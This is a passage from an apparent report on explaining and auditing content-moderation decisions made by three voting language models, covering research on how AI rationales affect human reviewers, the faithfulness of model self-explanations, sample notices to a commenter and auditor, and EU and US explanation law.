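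Sharing records for checking can also create legal problems. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for evaluating language models. Its browser interface is meant for subject specialists and compliance officers as well as programmers. The tool can compare the verdicts of several judges and show each token's probability where the model provides it. Simple measures, such as the overlap between two texts, run on the user's own server, but any measure that uses an outside model as a judge sends the text to that model's provider. Lucas and colleagues note that EU data protection law requires a formal agreement before an organisation passes personal data to an outside processor. An auditor who pastes the Mill Road record into a commercial chatbot for a second opinion may therefore break the law.

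Storage is a smaller worry if the platform avoids saving the same text repeatedly. If the invented platform judges a million comments a day and each record takes 10 kilobytes, the records take up 10 gigabytes a day, or under 4 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Including a full copy of a policy as long as Meta's in each record would add roughly 160 gigabytes a day. The platform should store each version of the policy and prompt once and put only the version number in the record.

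Long discussions take more storage space. In Wang and colleagues' cost test, three jurors and a moderator generated about 80,000 tokens, or around 300 kilobytes of text, for each maths solution they discussed. A discussion of one comment would be far shorter, but a platform that ran one for every comment would still have to store much more than three labels and three rationales per comment.

The platform also has to decide how long to keep the records. It could delete the comment and the account details once the time for an appeal has passed, and keep the answers, tallies and version numbers. That would protect the commenter and still let an auditor count how often the two ways of voting gave different results. But nobody could reread the comments to find out which result had been right. If the platform kept the full text of a small random sample, with tighter access, auditors could still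 check some of the results. The sample should include comments that stayed up, since auditors can't find what the models missed by looking only at removals.

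## Explaining the decision to the people concerned

The decision record for the invented Mill Road comment contains far more than the commenter would want to read, so somebody has to choose a few sentences to send. Model A's rationale is likely to be chosen because it is short, clear and supports the removal. However, a written reason can make people more willing to accept a decision without making them better at telling whether it was right. This also applies to the employee who handles the appeal, who might want to read the rationale too.

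### What a written reason does to a reviewer

Researchers from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social projects, tested this in a real competition. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had 72 experts and 156 other screeners decide which of 48 entries on health equity met a minimum standard. The criteria included matters of fact and matters of opinion. GPT-4 had recommended passing or failing each entry. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random:

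- no help from the AI
- the AI's recommendation alone
- the recommendation with a written rationale

Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On matters of opinion, they followed the AI 12 points more often when it gave a rationale, but on matters of fact the rationale made no significant difference. Experts and other screeners reacted alike, but "expert" meant someone with a connection to MIT Solve, such as an employee or sponsor. People with deep knowledge of health care might still be less swayed by the AI.

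A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), analysed 3,002 decisions. Screeners made better decisions with AI help, but the rationales added no further improvement. The newest version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. People who read a rationale were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, so they turned down more entries that an expert panel wanted to advance.

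According to the technology firm Okoone, screeners in that version agreed with the AI about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, compared with 54% when they hadn't seen its recommendation. If a rationale made little difference to overall agreement, the harm probably came from which recommendations people followed.

The versions differ on whether recommendations with rationales are better than no AI help at all, but neither reports that the rationales improved on a bare recommendation. The experiment covered one competition and one older model, and it judged correctness by the opinions of four experts, who could be wrong about an early-stage idea. Moderation also involves matters of opinion, such as whether "plague" denies people's humanity. If the result also holds for moderation, a reviewer who reads model A's rationale will be more likely to confirm a removal that they ought to reverse.

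Making the rationale less persuasive may not help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and Dhooghe (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were and found that they did not meaningfully affect accuracy compared with a prediction alone. The explanations increased reliance on the AI whether it was right or wrong.

An explanation's effect also depends on what the reader knows. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care doctors and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from images with different kinds of AI help (Digital Health Insights, 2026). According to VietNamNet's *AI y tế hỗ trợ chẩn đoán bệnh*, every kind made the lay people more accurate, mainly because they followed the AI. When the AI was wrong, written explanations misled them more than other kinds of help did and made them more confident in their mistakes.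 The doctors were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when they saw only the AI's prediction.

### When explanations help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that a model's explanations clearly helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw the model's answer and its explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer. The model alone got 60%. With the explanation, people accepted 89.2% of the model's correct answers, and when the model was wrong, they still answered correctly 47.5% of the time.

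These figures fit together in a simple formula. If m is the share of the model's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that people accept, and r the share of wrong answers that they correct, then:

accuracy = m · a + (1 − m) · r

For the LSAT, this gives 0.60 × 0.892 + 0.40 × 0.475 ≈ 0.725. By the same formula, an explanation can improve overall accuracy while making people worse at catching mistakes. In an invented example, a rationale makes reviewers accept more of a model's decisions, whether right or wrong.

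| What the reviewer sees | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions corrected | Accuracy if the model is right 95% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 90% | 40% | 87.5% | 70.0% |
| Label and rationale | 96% | 20% | 92.2% | 65.6% |

The rationale helps if the model is right more than about 77% of the time and hurts otherwise. A platform might see a benefit on ordinary comments and miss the harm on appeals, where the model is probably wrong more often. The platform should test reviewers on appealed comments and report a and r separately.

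Another task in the same research gives weak evidence that explanations did harm. People caught 16.2% of the model's errors when they saw an explanation and 37.5% when they saw the model's estimated probability of being right. But according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the researchers revised the paper in August 2026 and reported that the differences in error recovery between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

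SmarterArticles suggests that explanations help when readers can check them. The effort of checking also matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the reading task oneself, and people simply accepted the AI's decision.

A reviewer can read the 17-word Mill Road comment and check whether it likens people to a disease, so a rationale saves almost no work. For a hundred-page insurance claim, a rationale that points to the decisive page could save a lot.

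Explanations can also make people distrust a model without improving their decisions. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. A platform therefore can't judge an explanation by how often reviewers disagree with the model after reading it.

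### Predicting the model and understanding its grounds

The commenter may want to know what they can post next time, which requires predicting the system's decisions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation helps with this. People and language models predicted how a model would answer a changed version of a question. Explanations made both more accurate, and made the people more confident.

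This adds human readers to the evidence from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which used only language models as predictors. Without explanations, the predictors in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* expected the model to change its answer too often, while Hong and Roth's tended to repeat the model's original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency to repeat, most noticeably when the original answer was wrong. The difference between the studies fits Hong and Roth's finding that the measured benefit of explanations depends on how researchers construct the changed questions. A platform would have to test explanations on edits that its own users are likely to make.

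An explanation can also pass tests of faithfulness and still be useless to its reader. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. They then used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract passages from each case as explanations of the model's prediction.

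MaRC's passages did better than random ones on the faithfulness tests, scoring 0.61 against 0.25 for preserving the prediction on their own, and 0.78 against 0.45 for how much the prediction depended on them. One legal expert read only the extracted passages from ten cases and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. MaRC's passages failed on both counts in seven cases, and ISR's in nine.

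Many of the passages were broken fragments, such as "stated that, based", which the expert could hardly have found convincing whatever the classifier had relied on. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the explanations were unreadable than that the classifier's grounds were legally wrong. The failure rates are also very rough, since they come from ten cases and one evaluator. Still, giving the commenter even an accurate list of influential words could fail in the same way.

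Asking another model to check whether an explanation is good enough wouldn't have solved this. To find out whether people can use its explanations, a platform has to ask them. Namazov and colleagues had three older open models repeat the expert's evaluations, and the best agreement with the expert was a kappa of 0.40 on whether the passages were sufficient (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71).

### Showing that the models disagreed

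None of these experiments showed readers that models disagreed, or involved people whose own posts a platform had removed. The closest evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which examined inconsistencies within an explanation. Explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, but inconsistencies could reduce their reliance on wrong answers.

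A 2-to-1 vote might have a similar effect by prompting the reviewer to look more closely. It might also lead the reviewer to side with the majority, or make the commenter distrust the whole system. A platform could test this on old appeals for which several people had independently reached the same answer. It could show reviewers the final decision alone, the decision with model A's rationale, or all three models' answers and rationales with the vote. It could then measure how many right decisions reviewers accepted and how many wrong ones they corrected.

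The MIT Solve researchers propose testing a similar interface that gives reasons both for accepting and for rejecting an entry. Suh and colleagues (2025) go further by proposing to train a language model as a devil's advocate that challenges explanations. The invented platform already has opposing arguments in its three rationales, so it could show them without asking a model to write new ones.

The reviewer should probably read the comment and answer both conditions before seeing any of this. In the skin study, people relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before making their own judgement. The reviewer should also be able to answer "unclear". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were given difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access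 to the AI nearly eliminated their willingness to decline to answer. Participants with access were right about a third as often as those without it, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing mistakes reduced the effect but did not remove it. These experiments tested advice, not explanations, but a reviewer who sees "remove" is also receiving advice.

Having reviewers answer first also makes their reasons more informative. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent that randomly favoured one of two defensible options. The specialists chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A reviewer who confirms a removal after reading model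 A's rationale might likewise repeat it as their own reason, making the record appear to contain two independent opinions.

### Explanations people can act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that researchers should also judge explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and take useful action. A faithful explanation can be too technical to do this, as a table of gradients would be for the commenter. They suggest presenting a self-explanation to a human decision-maker as an argument to evaluate, not as an account of how the model reached its answer. Sarkar (2024) similarly argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that self-explanations can promote critical thinking but don't help people understand the model.

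People can act wrongly on an unfaithful explanation. Suppose the platform tells the commenter that "plague" was the problem. This explanation is clear and easy to act on, but if the commenter posts the comment again without that word, the platform will remove it again because "Clear them out" is enough on its own. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this objection and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". This is a problem for their proposal, because they also argue that current methods can't reliably test whether self-explanations are faithful. The paper sets out a position and doesn't test it in practice.

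A reviewer can weigh the argument that "plague" is an ordinary insult by reading the comment and the rule, whether or not that argument produced model B's answer. But advice about how to edit the comment depends on what would change the system's decision. The platform should therefore tell the commenter which points they can dispute, and suggest an edit only after testing it on all three models.

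Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend a fixed structure and a verification step when a language model puts technical results into words. The invented platform doesn't need a language model for most of the explanation, because an ordinary program can insert the votes, dates and voting rule into a template. A person can then check the few sentences about the models' stated reasons.

### A reply to the commenter

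The left column below is an invented reply to the commenter, who would receive it without the notes on the right. The law may require a notice to contain other information.

| Reply | Why the sentence is there |
|---|---|
| Our automated system removed your comment on 14 September 2026, and no person read it first. | The commenter learns that an appeal would bring the first human review. |
| We remove a comment only if it is aimed at a protected group and it denies that group's humanity or calls for harm. | The commenter needs the actual rule in order to argue that the comment didn't break it. |
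| Three AI models checked these two conditions, using your comment and the headline of the news story but no information about your account. | The commenter may suspect that their past posts counted against them, and the record shows that the models didn't receive any. |
| Two models answered yes to the first condition and two answered yes to the second, but only one answered yes to both. | This discloses the split. |
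| The other two models concluded that we should keep your comment. | Without this sentence, the commenter could assume that most of the models favoured removal. |
| We count the votes on each condition separately and remove a comment if both conditions get a majority, so we removed yours. | This explains the outcome, and "we" makes clear that the platform chose the voting rule. |
| The models' written reasons disagreed about whether you meant a religious group or a crowd of neighbours, and whether "plague" was more than an ordinary insult. | This tells the commenter what to address in an appeal. "Written reasons" avoids a claim about what caused the models' answers. |
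| You can ask a person to review the decision and explain what you meant. | The commenter can do this safely even if all three rationales are unfaithful. |

Several more natural-sounding sentences are missing because the platform has no evidence for them:

- "Your comment attacks a religious congregation and likens its members to a disease." Only model A reached both conclusions, so this would present one model's rationale as a shared finding.
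- "We removed your comment because of the word 'plague'." The platform hasn't rerun the whole vote without that word.
- "You can post the comment again if you take out 'plague'." This has the same problem, and could lead to another removal.
- "We would have removed the same comment about any other religion." The rule treats all religions equally, but the platform hasn't tested whether the models do.

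### A statement for the auditor

An auditor needs enough detail to check the decision and find its weak points, so the invented statement below includes the results of tests the platform ran after the removal.

| Statement | Why the sentence is there |
|---|---|
| At 09:12 on 14 September 2026, the platform sent models A, B and C the comment and the story's headline, with version 7 of the rule and prompt 12. | The auditor can find the exact texts and check that each model received the same ones. |
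| Models A and B answered yes to condition 1, and models A and C answered yes to condition 2, so each condition passed 2 to 1. | The auditor can recount the votes. |
| Models B and C returned "keep", so a vote on labels would have kept the comment. | This discloses the split and shows that the outcome depended on the voting rule. |
| The head of moderation approved the rule of counting each condition separately on 3 March 2026. | The auditor knows whom to ask about that choice. |
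| If any one of the four "yes" answers had been "no", the comment would have stayed up. | This shows how narrow the result was, and the auditor can confirm it without running a model. |
| In 20 later runs on condition 2, model A always answered yes and model B answered no 19 times. The platform has not rerun condition 1 or model C. | Chance is an unlikely explanation for A and B's disagreement, but nobody knows how stable C's decisive answer was. |
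| When the platform defined denying humanity to include comparisons with disease, model B answered yes to condition 2 in 17 of 20 runs. | Version 7 doesn't define the term, and this shows that a definition can change an answer. |
| Deleting "Clear them out" lowered model A's score for "remove" from 0.9 to 0.5, although its rationale doesn't mention that phrase. The platform has not tested the other two rationales. | The auditor learns that A's rationale is incomplete and that the faithfulness of the others is unknown. |

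It would be false to say that most of the models found a violation. Majority support for each condition also doesn't show that the removal was reliable, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. The statement doesn't claim that model B misunderstood the rule, because B's original answer may be the one the rule's authors would have wanted. For the same reason, the platform can't tell the auditor that the removal was correct until somebody decides what "denies that group's humanity" means.

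## What accountability requires beyond an explanation

Even if every sentence in the invented reply to the commenter and the invented statement for the auditor is true, the comment is still down, and neither document obliges anyone to reconsider its removal. An organisation can be completely open about a decision and still give the person it affects no way to challenge it.

### Four requirements

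For a decision made with language models, accountability in Bovens's sense comes down to four things:

1. an account that is true of the decision
2. someone able to test that account
3. someone with the power to change the outcome
4. a named party who answers for the decision and bears the consequences if it was wrong

The invented platform could meet the first of these and fail the rest, giving the commenter an accurate account of the vote but no way to change the outcome. It doesn't share the decision record outside the company, so the commenter has to take the account on trust. The employee who handles appeals is only allowed to check whether the platform followed its own procedure, which it did, so the appeal fails. The head of moderation who approved the voting rule has since left. The platform tells the commenter that the models made the decision, and the models' providers reply that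 customers decide what to do with the output.

Fixing only one of these failures wouldn't help much. If an outside auditor could rerun model C and found that it answered "yes" to condition 2 in only half the runs, nobody would have to act on that finding. If the appeals employee could restore comments, this comment might go back up, but the same voting rule would remove the next one like it. If a new head of moderation signed a false account of the decision, the commenter would have somebody to blame, but nobody could examine the decision itself.

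### Justifying a decision and describing its cause

People disagree about whether an institution's account of a decision must describe what caused it. On the justification view, the institution owes the person affected good reasons that they can contest, whether or not those reasons produced the decision. On the causal view, the institution has to disclose what produced it.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make the best case for the justification view. They borrow philosophy's distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows the donation service will test for it. His motive explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

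Babic and colleagues argue that courts already work with normative reasons. An American appeals court examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. It doesn't ask whether the judge, a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police, which even the judge may not know. They also argue that understanding a system isn't enough to make it acceptable. They imagine a simple, transparent program for allocating donated organs that lowers a patient's chances of receiving one if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood that program would trust it less. By contrast, people trust paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, because of clinical trials and regulators.

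Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies a similar argument to credit. He writes that nobody expects a judge to disclose which neurons fired during deliberations, yet technical explanations often offer something similar. Lawyers are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and when researchers showed them texts with the most influential passages highlighted, they didn't know how to interpret the highlighting. Górski compares a bank that buys a credit score to a court that hears an expert. A Polish court can't simply write that the expert decided the case. Similarly, a bank shouldn't just point to the score, but should set out the facts, the applicable legal and contractual provisions, and the argument that connects them.

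Two other papers lend this view some support. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that legally valid justifications could help people oversee AI systems they can't supervise directly, much as the reasons officials give partly make up for the public's inability to watch them work. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) recommends holding AI systems, for now, to a standard of explanation similar to the one for humans. At least one American court has also accepted something close to the justification view. In *Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, a company kept secret how a program that predicts reoffending works. According to Górski, the courts accepted this because there was a separate rationale for the decision.

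This view is hard to apply to language models because they can produce good reasons so easily. GPT-4, for example, defended both verdicts on the same hotel review. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the written reasoning of current models can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

Suppose model A, in the invented case, answers yes to condition 2 when the comment mentions a temple and no when the same comment mentions a church. Its rationale, that the comment likens people to a disease, might still be a good reason for removal. But a commenter who contested that reason would argue about the word "plague" and never learn that the model's answer depended on the religion.

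Reasons that justify a decision can also hide mistakes. An applicant who hears that their income is too low will try to earn more and may never find out that the lender's file contains someone else's bankruptcy.

Babic and colleagues accept one exception to their courtroom analogy, a trial judge who took a bribe. Discrimination seems very similar, because it also discredits a decision however good the stated reasons are. They answer, in effect, that a justification has to cover the pattern of outcomes as well as the single case. They imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule is still justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital is worse at recognising illness in Black patients.

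That is a good answer for a hospital or a regulator with thousands of cases, but it helps a single commenter less, because they can't see the pattern. It also raises the causal question again, since somebody has to find out why the imbalance arose before deciding whether the rule is justified.

The comparison with human judges also leaves out the safeguards that apply to judges but not to Model A. A judge normally hears both sides in public, has to step aside from a case with a conflict of interest, and can lose the job. These safeguards make it less risky to accept a judge's stated reasons without examining the motives behind them.

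Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, defend written reasoning on different grounds. They argue that cue tests confuse incomplete rationales with unfaithful ones, because any short text must omit most of a model's computation. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the rationales that failed a cue test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair point about measuring models, but it's less reassuring for someone who has to rely on a single rationale, because a rationale that omits the decisive role of religion misleads the reader about as badly as a false one.

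A justification seems to be enough only if someone has separately checked for forbidden grounds. The invented platform could have a person write and sign the reasons for removing the Mill Road comment, and separately test whether the models answer differently for a temple, a church and a mosque. It should not present the signed reasons as the cause of the models' answers.

In *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026) also distrust models' stated reasons and suggest a way to depend less on those reasons. An agency writing regulations, for example on pollution, would use a separate model to represent each affected group's preferences and then combine the preferences by a published rule.

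The choice of rule expresses a value that people can argue about. If residents vote on where to build several power plants, a majority may put them all in one neighbourhood, because everyone who lives elsewhere prefers that. Giving more weight to those who would suffer most makes this outcome less likely. The regulator would receive the result as a recommendation and might have to publish its reasons for departing from it.

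Under this proposal, anyone could see how the preferences led to the recommendation without asking a model for its reasons. But Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has built such a system for regulation, and the published rule covers only what happens once the preferences are in. If a model misrepresents what the residents want, the result will be wrong even when the rule is applied correctly. The researchers suggest letting people check how the system took account of their preferences, which would help if people did it. The invented platform's vote can likewise be traced only as far back as the models' answers, so a recount wouldn't show why model A answered yes.

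### What the law requires

The rules below come from three EU laws and one US law. The GDPR covers personal data, the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services that carry users' content, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending, and Regulation B contains its detailed rules.

| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Status in October 2026 |
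|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation in charge of the data owes the person, on request, meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | In force |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same organisation may make such decisions only in certain cases, and usually owes the person human intervention and a chance to state their view and contest the decision | In force; the European Commission proposed a rewording in November 2025 |
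| DSA, Article 17 | A hosting service owes the user a specific statement of reasons for removing or restricting their content | In force |
| DSA, Article 20 | An online platform, unless it is a small business, owes the user a free way to complain for at least six months after the decision | In force |
| AI Act, Article 12 | The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that it records events automatically | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit |
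| AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the system must assign competent people with authority to oversee it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps decide about them | From 2 December 2027 for the same uses |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system owes an affected person, on request, an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
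| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A lender owes a refused applicant the specific principal reasons | In force; a regulator withdrew its guidance on AI in May 2025 |

The leading judgment on the GDPR's right to an explanation is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the EU's Court of Justice. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found the opposite.

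An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year. The CJEU held that a formula or a description of every step would not satisfy the GDPR, because neither is concise and intelligible. Dun & Bradstreet instead had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a way that let CK understand which of her data it had used. The Court reasoned that she needed this to state her view and contest the decision.

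The judgment therefore supports Górski's view that people can't use a formula, but it also supports the other side of the dispute about reasons, because the words "actually applied" rule out reasons that merely sound right. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court had accepted a system's general weights without the reasons for the individual result. It's hard to see how that could satisfy the CJEU, which described a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result.

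A model's rationale would probably fail this test unless someone had shown that it was true of the decision. The CJEU did suggest that an Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had proposed such explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and change future ones. An organisation using a language model would have to test each explanation, since models are often wrong about how different data would change their own decisions.

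The judgment also comes closest of the rules here to covering disagreement between models. The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the difference between the score she received and the one used against her. Both results came from one company, so the ruling doesn't create a general right to know why two models differ. But when several models vote, the voting rule seems to be part of the procedure "actually applied", and an explanation that omitted it would be hard to defend.

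A company that claims a trade secret must still show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can therefore test the company's account even if CK can't. Her case also shows that a right may achieve little when nobody enforces it. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her an explanation, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. She was still in court over it when the CJEU gave its judgment more than five years later.

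Article 22 probably wouldn't cover the Mill Road removal, because losing one comment usually matters less than being refused credit. It might cover a restriction on an account that someone needs for work. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied the article to X, formerly Twitter, which had made it harder to find an account that Danny Mekić used professionally.

The DSA fits the invented case better. Article 17 requires the platform to give the commenter a statement of reasons covering the facts and circumstances it relied on, how it used automation, which of its rules the comment broke and why, and how the commenter can seek redress. The statement must be specific enough for the commenter to do so. In a parallel judgment, the Amsterdam court found that X had breached Article 17 by not giving Mekić a proper statement of reasons.

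Model A's rationale could fill the part of the notice that explains why the comment broke the rule, and the commenter wouldn't know that the other two models had returned "keep". Article 17 doesn't expressly require the platform to disclose the split. But the platform relied on two separate majorities, so it would misstate the basis for its decision if it sent model A's rationale as its own reason. The invented reply would be a much safer basis for a notice.

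Article 20 requires a platform to reverse its decision without undue delay if a complaint gives sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform may not decide them by automated means alone, so it can't pass the appeal to a fourth model and leave it there. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had broken the DSA's rules on appeals because users couldn't explain their side or send supporting evidence. Article 20 doesn't require the reviewer to see that the models disagreed, but a platform that hid this would make the reviewer's job needlessly harder.

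The AI Act wouldn't help the commenter much, because content moderation isn't on its list of high-risk uses. It would matter to an employer who used three models to sort job applications. Article 12 requires records of events, which could include each model's output, but it doesn't mention rationales or votes. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A rationale alone wouldn't describe that role. A full explanation would presumably mention that three models had voted, but no court has to read the article that way.

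According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That chapter contains Articles 12 and 26.

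Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date is harder to determine. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, and that the Omnibus postponed only individual duties and certain categories of system, so Article 86 may already apply. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new date as applying to the listed high-risk systems. Article 86 covers only decisions that rely on those systems, so it may be postponed too. An employer shouldn't rely on the later date without legal advice.

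Article 86 also doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right. Górski argues that this is the case for consumer credit, where the Consumer Credit Directive entitles a borrower to a clear explanation of an automated assessment, including its logic, significance and effects on the decision. EU countries have to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026. The borrower's right applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human makes the final decision.

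American credit law takes the causal view more openly than any of these. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) collects the relevant rules. The lender's stated reasons must accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, choose the closest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one, or say only that the applicant's score was too low. If the age of the applicant's car counted against them, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against them.

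The circular also explains why lenders must give reasons. Courts have held that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating, and that applicants can use the reasons to improve their credit or correct a mistake. A reason that could justify the decision but didn't lead to it serves neither purpose well.

A model-written rationale would meet these rules only if it named the factors the lender actually used. The CFPB concluded that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too complicated to understand. It also warned that explanations produced afterwards only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is.

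The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) records that the CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) adds that the CFPB didn't question the content of any of them in its notice and left open whether it would bring some back. The withdrawal left the Act and Regulation B in place, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, but they no longer have the regulator's own statement of how the rules apply to complex models.

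These rules don't mention disagreement between models, but they could still affect a lender that uses several. Suppose three models vote on a loan and the majority decides. One votes to refuse because of low income, another votes to refuse because of a short credit history, and the third votes to approve. The refusal needed both votes, so both factors were probably principal reasons, and a notice that gave only the first model's reason would leave one out. The rules quoted here don't require the lender to disclose that the third model voted to approve.

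### Who answers when several organisations are involved

When one organisation builds a model and another uses it, it is often unclear which of them owes the explanation. Górski notes that trade secrecy can keep each from learning how the other's part works. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was an extreme example of this problem. Opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families, and according to Górski, officials relied on the results because the "computer said so" and could not explain them further.

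The CJEU closed one such gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A credit agency could say it had only calculated a score, and the lender could say its own staff had made the decision, which would mean that nobody had made an automated decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In CK's case, the company that calculated the score therefore had to explain it, even though it was the phone company that had refused the contract.

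This reasoning probably doesn't fully apply to the providers of language models. A credit agency chooses the data and the scoring method, while the provider of model A only ran the invented platform's prompt on a comment the platform had sent. The platform also chose the rule, the cut-offs and the vote, so it should answer for the removal. The comparison would be much closer for a provider that sold a finished moderation service with its own policy and cut-off.

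The AI Act similarly requires the provider to build logging into the system, and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs and explain the decision. However, an organisation can become a provider without meaning to. If it uses a general-purpose model not previously classed as high-risk for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, Article 25 can give it the provider's duties as well. Those duties would be hard to fulfil for a closed model whose weights and training data the organisation has never seen.

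For the invented comment, the questions fall to different people.

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Why was a majority on each condition enough? | The platform's head of moderation, or whoever now holds that job |
| What text did each model receive? | The platform, and the hosting company for anything it added |
| Which exact version of model A ran? | The provider, unless the platform recorded it |
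| Why did model A answer yes to condition 2? | Perhaps nobody, though the provider is best placed to investigate |
| Can the comment go back up? | An employee with the authority to restore it |

The platform can't tell the commenter that the fourth question is for somebody else to answer. If it acts on an answer that neither it nor the provider can explain, it has chosen to take that risk, and American lenders in the same position couldn't use the model's opacity as a defence. Before using the model, the platform should therefore agree with the provider on access to logs, notice of changes and help with investigations. If it can't get those terms, it can still have a person decide cases like Mill Road, where one model's vote settles the outcome.
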